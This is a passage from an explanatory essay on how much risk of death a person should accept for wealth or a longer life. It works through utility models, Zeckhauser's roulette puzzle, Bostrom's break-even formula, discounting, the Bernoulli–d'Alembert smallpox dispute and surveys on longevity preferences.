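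The value of γ above which no prize is enough therefore depends on the risk of death. If a year of life is worth 6 times a year's spending, that cutoff is 1.83 for the revolver, 4.17 for the pill with a 5 percent risk, and about 9.2 for a 2 percent risk.

The most thorough survey of the evidence is probably Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova's *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025). It collects 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies, all using an equation that links how much people spend now and later to the return on their savings. The published estimates are too high because of publication bias, which also inflates the wage studies, and the values economists put into their models are higher still. After correcting for the bias, Elminejad and colleagues find an average γ of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

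Those averages imply anything from a ceiling of 2.7 percent (γ = 7) to no ceiling at all (γ = 1, the economics average). Small differences near γ = 1 matter a good deal, since the ceiling is already down to 25 percent at γ = 1.5. The ceiling also depends on whether a second billion dollars adds anything to a life. These studies provide little evidence on that, because they observe people whose spending changes by ordinary amounts.

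Jones prefers values of γ above 1 partly because, at 1 or below, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death, which he finds unappealing. He adds that much of economics also concentrates on values above 1. This is a reasonable way to choose a utility function, but someone who chose γ because they dislike extreme gambles can't then use that γ as evidence that extreme gambles are a mistake.

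Anyone can roughly estimate their own γ by imagining a coin flip that would either double their spending for the rest of their life or cut it by some fraction. If the largest cut they would accept is a half, their γ is 1. A third means a γ of 2, and about a quarter means 3. Howard's man has a γ of 3.3 at his present spending, and Jack's is around 4, which is why their ceilings are so low. Small changes in these answers have large effects. When Smith and Keeney halved Jack's tolerance for swings in spending, the value he put on an extra year of healthy life rose from about $196,000 to $1.6 million. When they doubled it, the value fell to about $90,000.

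### Zeckhauser's roulette

Suppose the player must play but can pay to have bullets removed from the gun. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, Pratt's coauthor, devised a puzzle about this case, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey also discussed. The economist Steven Landsburg gives one version in *Another Rationality Test* (2011), on his blog The Big Questions. You have no heirs you care about, so money is worthless to you after death. Would you pay more to remove both bullets from a six-shooter loaded with two, or one bullet from a six-shooter loaded with four?

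Almost everyone says the first, including Landsburg. He argues that the two are worth the same:

1. Removing both bullets from a six-shooter ends a one-in-three risk of death. So does removing the only bullet from a gun with three chambers, so the price should be the same.
2. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether you face execution or play with the three-chamber gun. You should still pay the same for its bullet, because if the coin goes against you, you won't miss the money.
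3. The four-bullet revolver works just like this. Half the time it lands on one of three bullets that are not for sale. Otherwise it lands on one of the other three chambers, and the bullet you can buy is in one of them.

In both cases, the most you should pay leaves you with a life worth two-thirds as much as your present one. With Jones's function at γ = 2, an average person would give up two-thirds of their spending for the rest of their life, or about $26,700 a year. Removing the only bullet from a six-shooter is worth just half of their spending, or $20,000 a year. Gould and Thaler's player also paid more for the same cut in risk when death was more likely, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "dead-anyway" effect. Yet people tend to put the highest price on removing the last bullet.

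The difference between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is even larger. Someone who would pay half their income to remove the only bullet from the gun would not put it in for any amount of money.

One of Landsburg's readers objected that if a life is worth V, removing two bullets saves V/3 and removing one saves only V/6, so the first must be worth twice as much. This calculation counts the payment in full, although a player with three bullets left in the gun has only a 50 percent chance of living to miss the money. Another reader changed the coin flip so that the player would be released instead of executed, and argued that the price should still stay the same, which leads to absurd results. Landsburg replied that a released player is alive and would rather be rich than poor, so the payment matters whichever way the coin lands.

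The online discussion *Zeckhauser's roulette* has a more extreme case. A gun has a trillion chambers. Two are empty, one holds a bullet you can pay to remove, and the rest hold bullets you can't remove. You will almost certainly die whether or not you pay. But removing that one bullet is worth exactly as much to you as removing both bullets from Landsburg's two-bullet revolver, because your payment matters only if the gun lands on one of the two empty chambers or the one with the removable bullet. One participant suggests a version in which you pay only if you survive. Some of the others then find it obvious that the prices are equal, though at least one doubts that it is still the same problem.

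Some philosophers blame utility theory, not the players. *Utility theory and the Bayesian paradigm* (1989) treats the equal prices as a problem for utility theory and describes a less demanding theory, in which people maximize the expected value of the total consequences of their actions. On this view, utility theory is correct only for people who meet certain further conditions. Total consequences might include how a person came to die. In the online discussion, one participant says that dying from the two-bullet gun would make him a cheapskate who could have saved himself, while with four bullets he would be a victim either way. If he really cares about that difference, paying more to remove the two bullets is not a mistake.

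### Heirs and good causes

Most people care what happens to their money after they die. In Howard's black pill example, a man who dies leaves the payment in his estate, and Howard counts it as worthless to him only to keep the model simple. If the man cares about his heirs, the ceiling depends on when the prize is paid.

Suppose the player gets the money before pulling the trigger, so the family keeps it whatever happens. At γ = 2, life is worth 6 now and 7 with unlimited wealth, and dying with the present estate is worth 0. If dying and leaving a vast fortune is worth 1, the break-even risk for unlimited wealth is 1/(7 − 1), or 16.7 percent, the same as with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. Leaving the fortune to heirs therefore has to be worth only a sixth as much as one's present life to raise the ceiling to that level.

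If only survivors collect, as in the usual game, having heirs makes the bet worse, because they get nothing if the player dies and may lose the income they live on. If that makes dying worth −1 instead of 0, the ceiling falls to 1/8, or 12.5 percent. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention life insurance as a sign that, for some people who support a family, an extra dollar is worth more after their death than while they are alive.

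Heirs can also reverse the answer to Zeckhauser's puzzle. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of a person who values an extra dollar a fifth as much if they die as if they live. If this person has $50 and has to play, they should be willing to pay about $41 to remove both of two bullets and $38 to remove one of four. If every dollar counts the same, in life or in death, removing the pair is worth exactly twice as much as removing the single bullet. The common intuition that removing the pair is worth more may come from people considering their families even when asked to ignore them.

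Money for good causes can remove the ceiling. In *Zeckhauser's roulette*, one participant distinguishes money for candy bars, which are no use to a dead player, from money for malaria victims, which helps them whether or not the player survives. Somebody who plans to give away the whole prize runs out of uses for it more slowly than somebody who wants a better house, because after a thousand lives are saved there are still more to save. If each additional life counts as much as the one before, a large enough prize can justify any risk short of certain death.

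Every model in this section also assumes that money can't buy a longer life. Jones stresses that extra years of life don't lose value the way extra spending does, because they are measured in the same units as the risk of death. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth makes each year a sixth better, so to someone with 40 years left, that wealth is worth about 6.7 more years of ordinary life.

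## How many years of life would make up for the risk

Under Jones's function at γ = 2, even unlimited wealth does not make up for one round of Russian roulette. Someone with 40 years left needs a prize worth eight more years, because they collect it only if they survive. Eight extra years of life would be just enough.

With a prize paid in years, nobody has to work out how many dollars make up for a year. Let L0 be the years a person can expect without the bet and L1 the years they can expect with the prize. Taking the bet gives them (1 − p) × L1 years on average and declining gives them L0, so the break-even risk is

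1 − L0/L1

This is the earlier formula, 1 − 1/U, with L1/L0 in place of U. The acceptable risk has no ceiling below 100 percent, because a long enough life makes up for any risk short of certain death.

Rearranging the formula shows that a person with L0 years left needs L0 × p/(1 − p) extra years to make up for a risk p of death. For a 5 percent risk and 40 years left, that is 40 × 0.05/0.95, or 2.1 years.

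| Death risk | Extra years needed with 10 years left | With 40 years left | With 60 years left | With 40 years left, at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| 16.7% (one bullet in six) | 2 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 60 | no number is enough |

Older people need fewer extra years to make up for the risk, since they have fewer years to lose. The last column discounts later years at 3 percent a year. The risk comes now, but the extra years come at the end of a life, 40 years away, when each is worth about 30 percent of a present year. Discounting doubles the number of extra years needed to make up for the risk of the pill and raises the number for the revolver to 21.

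### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400) comes from a model with only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years is life expectancy if rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult. If ageing remains and medicine adds only 20 years, the break-even risk falls to 33 percent. The model covers everyone alive, but the same arithmetic applies to one person offered a pill. It also leaves out the option of waiting, and a person who could wait for a safer pill would have a better alternative than 40 years.

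The answer hardly depends on the 1,400-year figure, which assumes that no accident, war or new disease will make the world more dangerous for over a millennium. A prize of 400 years still gives a break-even risk of death of 90 percent, and a prize of 4,000 years gives 99 percent. The answer depends much more on the assumption that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year.

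### If later years count for less

The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. If a person has a constant yearly death rate m and a discount rate ρ, their remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) present years. Bostrom uses 1/40 for m without the prize and 1/1,400 with it. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the two lives are worth 18.2 and 32.6 present years, so the break-even risk is 44 percent. Living forever would be worth only 33.3 present years, which would raise the break-even risk to 45 percent. Discounting therefore limits the value of a long life, much as a γ above 1 limits the value of money.

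Assuming a constant death rate makes the bet look better than it is here. It implies that 2.5 percent of people with 40 years left die within a year, but a typical 40-year-old in a rich country has a much lower risk and loses years mostly in old age, when they count for least. The Department of Health and Human Services values a 40-year-old's remaining life at 23.1 present years, also discounted at 3 percent. Using that figure instead of 18.2 lowers the break-even risk to 29 percent.

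It is unclear whether a 3 percent discount rate is reasonable. Bostrom includes only pure impatience in the discount rate, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. At 3 percent, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year now. Government agencies base their discount rates largely on the interest on savings, which is a poor guide to how much anyone wants to be alive in a hundred years.

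### If each extra year adds less

A person may also care less about each added year because they already have so many, whenever the years come. With risk aversion γ over years, the break-even risk becomes

1 − (L0/L1)^(1 − γ)

For the 1,400-year prize, the highest risk of death worth taking is 93 percent at γ = 0.26, 83 percent at 0.5 and 30 percent at 0.9. At γ = 1 or above it is zero, because dying at once then has infinitely negative utility, so no prize could justify any risk of it. But people have dangerous operations in order to live longer, so values of γ that are ordinary for money, such as 2, cannot be right for years of life.

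Bostrom's middle case, γ = 0.26, comes from studies that model the value of a life as its length raised to a power. The power is 1 minus γ, or 0.74. One of his sources is a Spanish study described in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the person's health.) The researchers asked 977 people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in various states of illness. They used the answers to predict how another 300 people would choose between mixtures of good and bad health. Counting every year equally gave significantly wrong predictions for 34 of 41 states of illness, while a power of 0.65 did so for only nine.

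That makes γ 0.35, which is Bostrom's high case. The earlier studies that Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues list have average powers from 0.74 to 1.03. The most curved of these, 0.74, matches Bostrom's middle case.

The Spanish questions were very different from the bet, though. Respondents considered ten years of life rather than centuries, and the mixtures differed only in the first year. The questions also involved no gambling, so the result leaves out any dislike of risking one's life. Nor does it distinguish impatience from the falling value of extra years. Bostrom's later models apply 0.26 to years he has already discounted at 3 percent, which may count impatience twice. Doing both lowers the break-even risk for the 1,400-year prize from 44 to 35 percent.

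A larger survey suggests that the value of extra years falls faster. In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 people chose online between longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them. The best-fitting power was 0.415, so γ is about 0.585 and the break-even risk is 77 percent.

Readers can find their own γ by asking what risk of immediate death they would accept to double the years they have left. A γ of 0.26 means accepting up to 40 percent, which is probably more than most people would. Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin flip on these terms, and that some would refuse even with $10,000 added. Someone who would accept at most 5 percent has a γ of about 0.93. Since 1,400 years is a little over five doublings of 40, that person's break-even risk for the big prize is 23 percent. For someone who would accept at most 1 percent,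 the break-even risk is 5 percent, which is just enough to justify taking the pill.

A cruder approach is to ignore every year beyond some horizon. If a person is sure of 40 more years and counts only the next 50, the pill adds just ten years that count, however long it would let them live. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/50, or 20 percent.

| How the years count | Break-even risk for 1,400 years instead of 40 | For 60 years instead of 40 |
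|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97% | 33% |
| 1.5% discount rate | 61% | 21% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 5% discount rate | 32% | 11% |
| γ = 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| γ = 0.5 | 83% | 18% |
| γ = 0.585 | 77% | 15% |
| γ = 0.9 | 30% | 4% |
| 3% discount rate and γ = 0.26 | 35% | 11% |
| Nothing after the next 50 years | 20% | 20% |

The discounted rows use constant death rates, as Bostrom does. Every entry in the 1,400-year column is above the revolver's 16.7 percent, but half the entries in the 60-year column are below it. All entries are above the pill's 5 percent except the one for a γ of 0.9 and a prize of 20 extra years. So for a risk of a few percent, the choice of row rarely changes the answer. Someone who still wouldn't take the pill needs either a γ very close to 1 or an objection that these formulas leave out, such as not wanting to live that long.

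Jones found a similar effect when he asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for the benefits of AI. In *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from Stanford's institute for economic policy, he explains that halving death rates raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. The formula here gives 23 percent if halving death rates doubles life expectancy from 40 years to 80 and the discount rate is 3 percent.

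### Better years as well as more of them

A cure for ageing would presumably also make the years better. Bostrom gives life a quality weight, q0 without the prize and q1 with it, and the break-even risk becomes

1 − (q0 × L0)/(q1 × L1)

If life after the bet is twice as good, the break-even risk for the 60-year prize rises from 33 to 67 percent. For the 1,400-year prize, it rises only from 97 to 98.6 percent because it is already close to 100. Quality matters far more if later years count for less. With a 3 percent discount rate and γ = 0.26, doubling the quality of life raises the break-even risk for 1,400 years from 35 to 61 percent.

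In Bostrom's standard case, life becomes twice as good, which he calls a small difference. It looks large next to what health and money could plausibly add. In *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021), a 40-year-old American has 39.5 years left, which poor health reduces to the equivalent of 30.4 healthy ones. Perfect health to the end would therefore make the remaining years about 30 percent better. Unlimited wealth would add a sixth, by Jones's function at γ = 2. Together they would make life about 1.5 times as good. The rest would have to come from things that neither measure includes, such as the company of friends and parents who would otherwise have died.

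Perfect health with no extra years of life still justifies a 23 percent risk of death (1 − 30.4/39.5). This is higher than the risk from one bullet in six chambers, and higher than the risk any amount of money could justify for the average person at γ = 2.

If a risk is taken once and every year of life counts equally, the break-even risk for better health does not depend on age. A life that is 10 percent better justifies a 9 percent risk of death whether 10 years remain or 60. Remaining life expectancy does matter for a drug that raises the death rate for as long as the patient takes it. ISPOR's *The QALY Model Upside-Down* (2014) reports a proof by Garcia-Hernandez that the extra death rate a person will tolerate for a lasting improvement is inversely proportional to their remaining life expectancy. A 10 percent improvement justifies an extra 0.25 percentage points of risk a year for someone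 with 40 years left and 1 percentage point a year for someone with 10.

### What slower ageing is worth in money

Scott and colleagues use a value of a statistical life of $11.5 million to calculate what people would pay for longer or healthier lives. They name four cases after fictional characters. Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels*, live longer but keep getting frailer. Dorian Gray stays healthy but lives no longer. Peter Pan ages more slowly, so he lives longer and stays healthier. Wolverine, a comic-book hero whose body repairs itself, has his biological age turned back once, at 65.

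At age 40, an extra year of the Struldbrugg kind is worth $199,400 or $232,000, depending on how the fall in death rates is spread over a lifetime. An extra year of good health without a longer life is worth about twice as much, $429,700 or $472,700. Slower ageing that adds one year to life expectancy is worth $333,900, and each further year is worth less, down to $189,600 for the thirtieth. Older people would pay more for the first year of slower ageing ($380,200 at age 80), mainly because they are more likely to live to enjoy it.

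Scott and colleagues don't consider gambles, but we can use their figures to value one. A prize must be worth about $605,000 to make up for a 5 percent risk of losing a life worth $11.5 million, allowing for the chance of not surviving to collect it. Two years of slower ageing are worth $662,000 at age 40, which would be enough. The one-in-six risk of Russian roulette requires $2.3 million, or between seven and eight years. Twenty years are worth about $5.7 million, so the break-even risk is 5.7/(11.5 + 5.7), or 33 percent.

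These answers are almost the same as those the simple formula gave for someone with 40 years left, which were 2.1 years, 8 years and 33 percent. The agreement is partly luck, because in this model discounting lowers the value of late years by about as much as better health raises it. The $11.5 million is an average for ages 25 to 65, so the true figure for a 40-year-old may differ.

This result is much less sensitive than the ceilings on money to errors in the wage studies. If those studies exaggerate the value of a statistical life, they should exaggerate the value of extra years roughly in proportion, because Scott and colleagues define it as the increase in that same value. The break-even risk is a ratio of the two, so it would stay about the same. By contrast, the limit for unlimited wealth ranged from 6 to 35 percent, depending on the estimate of a year's value.

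Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year of life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to the United States, and ten years $367 trillion. These totals are hard to reconcile with their values for individuals. A first added year is worth least to a newborn, at $178,700, but even at that rate the total for 325 million Americans would be $58 trillion. A 2013 study estimated $7.1 trillion for 2.2 added years, counting only people over 51. When Scott and colleagues restrict their model to people over 50 and match the 2013 study's other settings, they get $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap to the 2013 study's assumption that the improvement arrives gradually.

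Later estimates look smaller, partly because they are yearly. Scott, Ashwin and colleagues estimate in *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* that, across a range of countries, one more year of life expectancy from slower ageing is worth 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually. Fitt Insider (2026), a health industry newsletter, cites a Silver Linings Bio report estimating that slowing ageing by one year would add $408 billion a year to American GDP. That is a little over 1 percent of GDP, and it measures output, not what people would pay. A retired woman who spends an extra healthy year gardening and seeing her grandchildren adds almost nothing to GDP, though that year may be what she would take the risk for.

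## Why people refuse bets that the arithmetic favors

A 1,400-year life justifies a death risk of at least 20 percent, however people count the years. Many people would still refuse the pill, which carries a 5 percent risk. Mathematicians were arguing about refusals like this as early as 1760, when the risky treatment was inoculation against smallpox.

### The smallpox dispute

Inoculators put material from a smallpox sore into the skin of a healthy person. This usually caused a mild illness followed by lifelong immunity, but it killed some patients. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician and physician, calculated how much life people could gain by taking this risk. He assumed that smallpox infects one in eight unprotected people each year and kills one in eight of those it infects. He started from a life expectancy at birth of 26 years and 7 months and found that it would be 29 years and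 9 months without smallpox (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002, *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*).

By the formula for years of life, that gain gives a newborn a break-even risk of 1 − 26.6/29.75, or nearly 11 percent. The real risk was much smaller. According to Spadafora, in *Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent in the enlightenment*, the London physician James Jurin collected reports of 724 inoculations in the 1720s, of which 14, or about 2 percent, were fatal. By 1760 people were using figures well below 1 percent.

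Bernoulli also imagined a bet very close to the pill. His 1760 essay, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, divides all deaths into 14 classes of disease and supposes that each has its own inoculation, which kills 1 person in 100. Someone who takes all 14 survives with a probability of 0.99^14, or 87 percent, and the survivors stay healthy until they die in extreme old age. Bernoulli thought this bet well worth taking, since disease already killed a quarter or more of all children in their first year. If extreme old age means 80, a newborn with a life expectancy of 26.6 years breaks even at a risk of 1 − 26.6/80, or 67 percent.

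The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the smallpox calculation at the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1760. He told Voltaire that he objected only to the reasoning of inoculation's supporters, not to inoculation itself. In a note that accompanies *On the Duration of Life*, he considers a patient who can expect to live *a* more years and has a 1 in 300 risk of dying within a month. In return, the patient gains *c* years after those *a* years. The usual calculation compares the expected loss, *a*/300 years, with the gain of *c* years. For someone with 30 years left, the expected loss is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, so a gain of even one year looks excellent.

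D'Alembert thought the comparison gave too much weight to the extra years, which come late, perhaps after 60, when infirmity makes them worth less. He also thought it gave too little weight to the risk, which falls within days. He admitted that any rule for adjusting either figure would be a guess.

The point about old age is a weaker objection to inoculation than he supposed. In Bernoulli's model, smallpox infects half of all unprotected children in less than six years, so the average gain of three years comes mostly from children who would have died young and instead get decades of life, starting almost at once. The objection applies better to the pill, whose extra years come only at the end of an ordinary lifespan.

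D'Alembert made a stronger objection when he asked why the average should measure anyone's prospects. Newborns of the time lived 26 years on average, according to one set of figures, but another set shows that half died by about age eight. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that, on the mortality table Bernoulli used, ending smallpox would raise the average lifespan by three years and the median by 14.

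He also accused inoculation's supporters of confusing the interest of the State with that of the individual. Suppose an inoculation killed one citizen in five and kept the other four healthy until 100. He wrote that a government could accept this without hesitation because it sees all citizens as alike, but each citizen puts their own survival first. Bernoulli had given him some grounds for the charge by mentioning, in his essay in favor of inoculation, that each additional subject would bring the king about 20 livres a year.

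Bernoulli took the criticism badly. In 1768 he complained to the mathematician Leonhard Euler about d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had resolved to read nothing more that d'Alembert wrote. As a result, he missed d'Alembert's useful method for removing one cause of death from a mortality table. It works for any disease, while Bernoulli's works only for infections that leave survivors immune.

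### D'Alembert's lottery

D'Alembert proposed a lottery to show that averages mislead. Half the people who enter die at once, and the rest live another 100 years, or another 1,000. The average is 50 or 500 years, more than anyone can ordinarily expect, yet he asked who would want to enter. He explained that ordinary life spreads the risk of death over a long time, so that it is slight at any moment, while the lottery concentrates it in one. He wrote that everybody allows for this difference without thinking, but that everyone who calculated probabilities had neglected it.

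Caplan's coin flip for immortality, proposed 240 years later, is the same lottery with a bigger prize. Caplan made a similar guess about how many people would accept.

People may refuse these bets because each extra year of life is worth less to them than the one before. Bernoulli could have offered this explanation himself, since he had argued in 1738 that people should judge a gamble for money by how much the winnings matter to them, which depends on how rich they already are. But his smallpox figures are life expectancies, which count every year equally.

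Another way is to discount later years, which comes closer to what d'Alembert said about time. Suppose someone sure of 40 more years is offered an endless life at some risk of dying now. At a yearly discount rate of ρ, the first 40 years make up a share 1 − e^(−40ρ) of the value of living forever. The break-even risk is the remaining share, e^(−40ρ), which is also the value of a year of life 40 years from now relative to a year today. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the break-even risk is 30 percent, so this person should refuse a coin flip between death and endless life.

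The table gives the γ (the rate at which extra years lose value) or the discount rate that would justify refusing each bet. The figures are calculated as if every life had a fixed length.

| Bet, for someone sure of 40 more years | Refuse if γ is above | Or if the discount rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% death risk, 100 years if you survive | 0.24 | 0.8% |
| 50% death risk, 1,000 years | 0.78 | 1.7% |
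| 5% death risk, 60 years | 0.87 | 6.8% |
| 5% death risk, 1,400 years | 0.99 | 7.5% |

Refusing d'Alembert's lotteries is easy to justify. Bostrom's middle value for γ, 0.26, is enough to justify refusing the 100-year version, and a discount rate of 2 percent is enough for both. Refusing the pill is harder to justify. At a discount rate of 7.5 percent, a year of life 40 years from now is worth less than three weeks of life today, and few people plan their pensions that way. So someone can share d'Alembert's horror of the lottery and still have no good reason, on these grounds, to refuse the pill.

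### The weight of a sure thing

Perhaps the trouble lies in how people treat the probabilities. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. Among its claims is that people give small probabilities too much weight and near-certainties too little, so that the step from 95 percent to 100 percent matters far more than the step from 50 to 55. In a 1992 paper they gave the weight of a probability p of winning as

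w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

and estimated δ at 0.61 from the choices of 25 graduate students between cash gambles.

With that value, a 95 percent chance of surviving gets a weight of only 0.79. The prize must then make life 26 percent better, instead of 5 percent, to justify the pill. For someone with 40 years left who counts all years equally, that means about ten extra years instead of two. D'Alembert's patient has a 299 in 300 chance of surviving, and the same formula gives that chance a weight of 0.95, so a 1 in 300 risk feels like a risk of about 1 in 20.

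This may be the best description of why people hesitated over inoculation, but it doesn't explain why they would turn down a very long life. Even at a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years instead of 40 makes life 79 percent better by Bostrom's formula, well above the 26 percent required. Twenty extra years make it only 18 percent better, so a person with these weights would refuse a pill that offered them. Weights measured with small sums of money may not apply to death at all. Kahneman and Tversky also meant the weights to describe people's choices, and many people who see that they have treated 5 percent as 21 percent will want to correct the mistake.

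### Refusing to average at all

D'Alembert sometimes went further, claiming in *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* that certainty is to mere probability as infinity is to one. He would readily choose an even chance of 1,000 écus over a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million, although both are worth 500 écus on average. Rohrbasser (2011), in *Les hasards de la variole*, treats him as an exemplary skeptic about applying probability to decisions about human life.

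Bernoulli can easily explain the choice about the écus, since a million is worth much less than a thousand times as much as a thousand. The infinite premium on certainty is harder to accept, and it would not settle the matter anyway, because someone who declines the pill is not certain to live 40 more years and could die next week. D'Alembert's letters also mistakenly count heads on the first toss of a coin, tails followed by heads, and tails followed by tails as three equally possible cases, although the first is twice as likely as each of the others. His complaint about life does not depend on this mistake, but the mistake can't have helped him persuade mathematicians.

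One argument for refusing is that averages describe groups, while each person has only one life. If a thousand people take a pill with a 5% risk of death, about 50 die and the others gain enormously. No one gets the average result, because the dead can't share in what the others won.

Suppose, though, that the pill came as 100 tablets, each with a death risk of 0.05 percent and a hundredth of the extra years. Each tablet's risk is less than a healthy young adult's risk of dying in a year, and plenty of people who refuse the pill would take one tablet. If they survive, they have nearly the same reason to take the next. By the hundredth they will have run a total risk of 4.9 percent, almost the same as the pill's. D'Alembert could reply that taking the tablets over 30 years spreads the danger thinly, as a logging career does, but that reply would be weaker for someone who takes all 100 in an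 afternoon.

### How people choose between lives of different lengths

In *Evidence on Individual Preferences for Longevity Risk* (2013), the economists Delprat, Leroux and Michaud tested attitudes to lifespan by asking 1,425 Americans aged 40 to 60 whether they would rather live to exactly 80 or have an even chance of dying at 70 or at 90. Another question used the ages 65 and 95. In every case, they told respondents to assume that their health and standard of living would stay the same each year. People who count all years equally should be indifferent. People who prefer the sure 80 are risk-averse over lifespan, and those who prefer the gamble are risk-seeking.

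Hammitt and Tunçel (2015), in *Preferences for Life-Expectancy Gains*, tested this less directly by offering more than 1,000 French residents aged 20 to 69 three ways to lower their death rate, each adding about one month to life expectancy. The first lowers the rate for the next ten years only, the second lowers it by the same amount at every age, and the third lowers it by the same percentage at every age, which mostly helps the old. A risk-averse person should prefer the early reduction because it makes a short life less likely, while a risk-seeking person should prefer the later one.

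They also summarize several earlier studies. In two surveys, Corso and Hammitt (2001) asked people to make four or five choices between pairs of gambles on length of life. Nielsen and colleagues (2010) used much the same method as Hammitt and Tunçel, with people aged about 40 in Newcastle. Pliskin and colleagues (1980) asked ten health-policy professors at Harvard a single question.

| Study | People | Risk-averse | Neutral | Risk-seeking |
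|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delprat and colleagues, 70 or 90 | 1,425 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Delprat and colleagues, 65 or 95 | 1,425 | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Hammitt and Tunçel | over 1,000 | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Corso and Hammitt, four choices | 865 | 14% | not given | 11% |
| Corso and Hammitt, five choices | 610 | 13% | not given | 9% |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 129 | 22% | 6% | 23% |
| Pliskin and colleagues | 10 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

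Where a row adds up to less than 100 percent, the remaining respondents did not hold to one attitude throughout. In Corso and Hammitt's surveys, about three-quarters of respondents fell into this group.

Respondents showed little general aversion to gambling with their lifespan. Risk-seekers were nearly as common as the risk-averse, except when Delprat and colleagues widened the gap between the good and bad outcomes. The researchers also asked how low the sure age would have to fall before people changed their answer. Leaving out those who never switched, respondents would give up about five months on average to avoid the gamble between 70 and 90. For someone of 51, the average age in the sample, that implies a γ of about 0.26, which matches Bostrom's middle value, though partly by luck. Richer people were more averse to the gamble. Among those earning over $50,000, 45 percent preferred the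 sure 80, compared with 25 percent of those earning under $25,000.

Hammitt and Tunçel also estimated how quickly their respondents discount money. The median rate was 5 percent a year and the mean 12 percent. Someone who discounted years of life at 5 percent would accept a 14 percent risk of death for endless life, but at 12 percent they would accept a risk of less than 1 percent. A minority of very impatient people may therefore have a consistent reason to refuse the pill, if they are as impatient about life as about money.

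Neither survey asks people to accept an added risk of dying soon, which was d'Alembert's concern. In the American survey, the unlucky die at 65 or 70, which was years away for everyone who answered. In the French one, every option makes death less likely. Patients with a bad prognosis look more cautious. According to Hammitt and Tunçel, McNeil and colleagues found in 1978 that 12 of 14 lung-cancer patients were risk-averse over spans of zero to 25 years.

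Health economists use a method called the *standard gamble*, which includes a risk of immediate death. A person imagines living with some illness and chooses between staying that way and taking a treatment that cures them with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The p at which they are undecided is their utility for life with the illness. Someone undecided at p = 0.95 has a utility of 0.95 and a break-even risk of 5 percent for the cure. This is the pill bet with health as the prize. People usually rate an illness as milder on this test than when asked how many years of life they would give up to be rid of it. The common explanation is that the prospect of dying now makes them cautious, which is roughly what d'Alembert had in mind.

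### Would people want the years for free?

Some refusals have nothing to do with risk. The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) found more people against the treatment than for it, as Barnett and Helphrey's survey on endless life did, although Pew's prize was more modest. In the Pew survey, 38 percent of American adults said they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, and 56 percent said they would not. Yet about two-thirds thought most other people would want them.

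How much people want a longer life depends heavily on what they imagine the extra years would be like. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner, Fortney and colleagues asked 1,000 people to choose among lifespans. When promised lasting mental and physical health, about four in five wanted to live to 120 or longer. The samples and wording differ, so the gap from Pew's 38 percent doesn't isolate the effect of good health, but it suggests that many people who say no are imagining another 40 years of frailty and dependence.

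Survey answers are also a poor guide to whether people would accept a real gamble, because saying yes to a survey carries no risk. Some who say yes would surely refuse a 1 percent chance of dying.

### The Makropulos case

The best-known argument that endless life would be bad comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has been 42 for 300 years thanks to an elixir of life. She has become cold and bored, and nothing matters to her anymore. She refuses another dose and dies.

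Williams thought her boredom was to be expected. We have some desires, like the desire to eat dinner tonight, only on the assumption that we will be alive. Others, which he called *categorical desires*, give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Williams argued that someone whose character stays roughly the same will eventually run out of these, and then everything that could happen to them will already have happened. If their character changes enough to supply new ones, it is unclear why they should care now about the stranger who will have those desires. Even so, he thought death harms anyone who still has categorical desires, whether they die at 40 or at 90.

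In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that only some pleasures wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can may never want to climb it again. But good food, music, sex and prayer can please us over and over if we space them out, and a life can hold a mixture of them. Ordinary lives are also full of changes of character. A woman of 70 may have almost nothing in common with herself at ten, but few people would think the ten-year-old had no reason to want to grow old.

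The argument is also weaker against the pill than against Caplan's "forever", because people who have had enough can stop taking treatment, as Elina did. If everyone became as bored as she was after 300 years and stopped, the pill would give them 300 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 87 percent. The 5 percent pill would be a bad bet only if boredom set in within two or three years after a normal lifespan, at least for someone who values each year equally.

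### A full life at seventy

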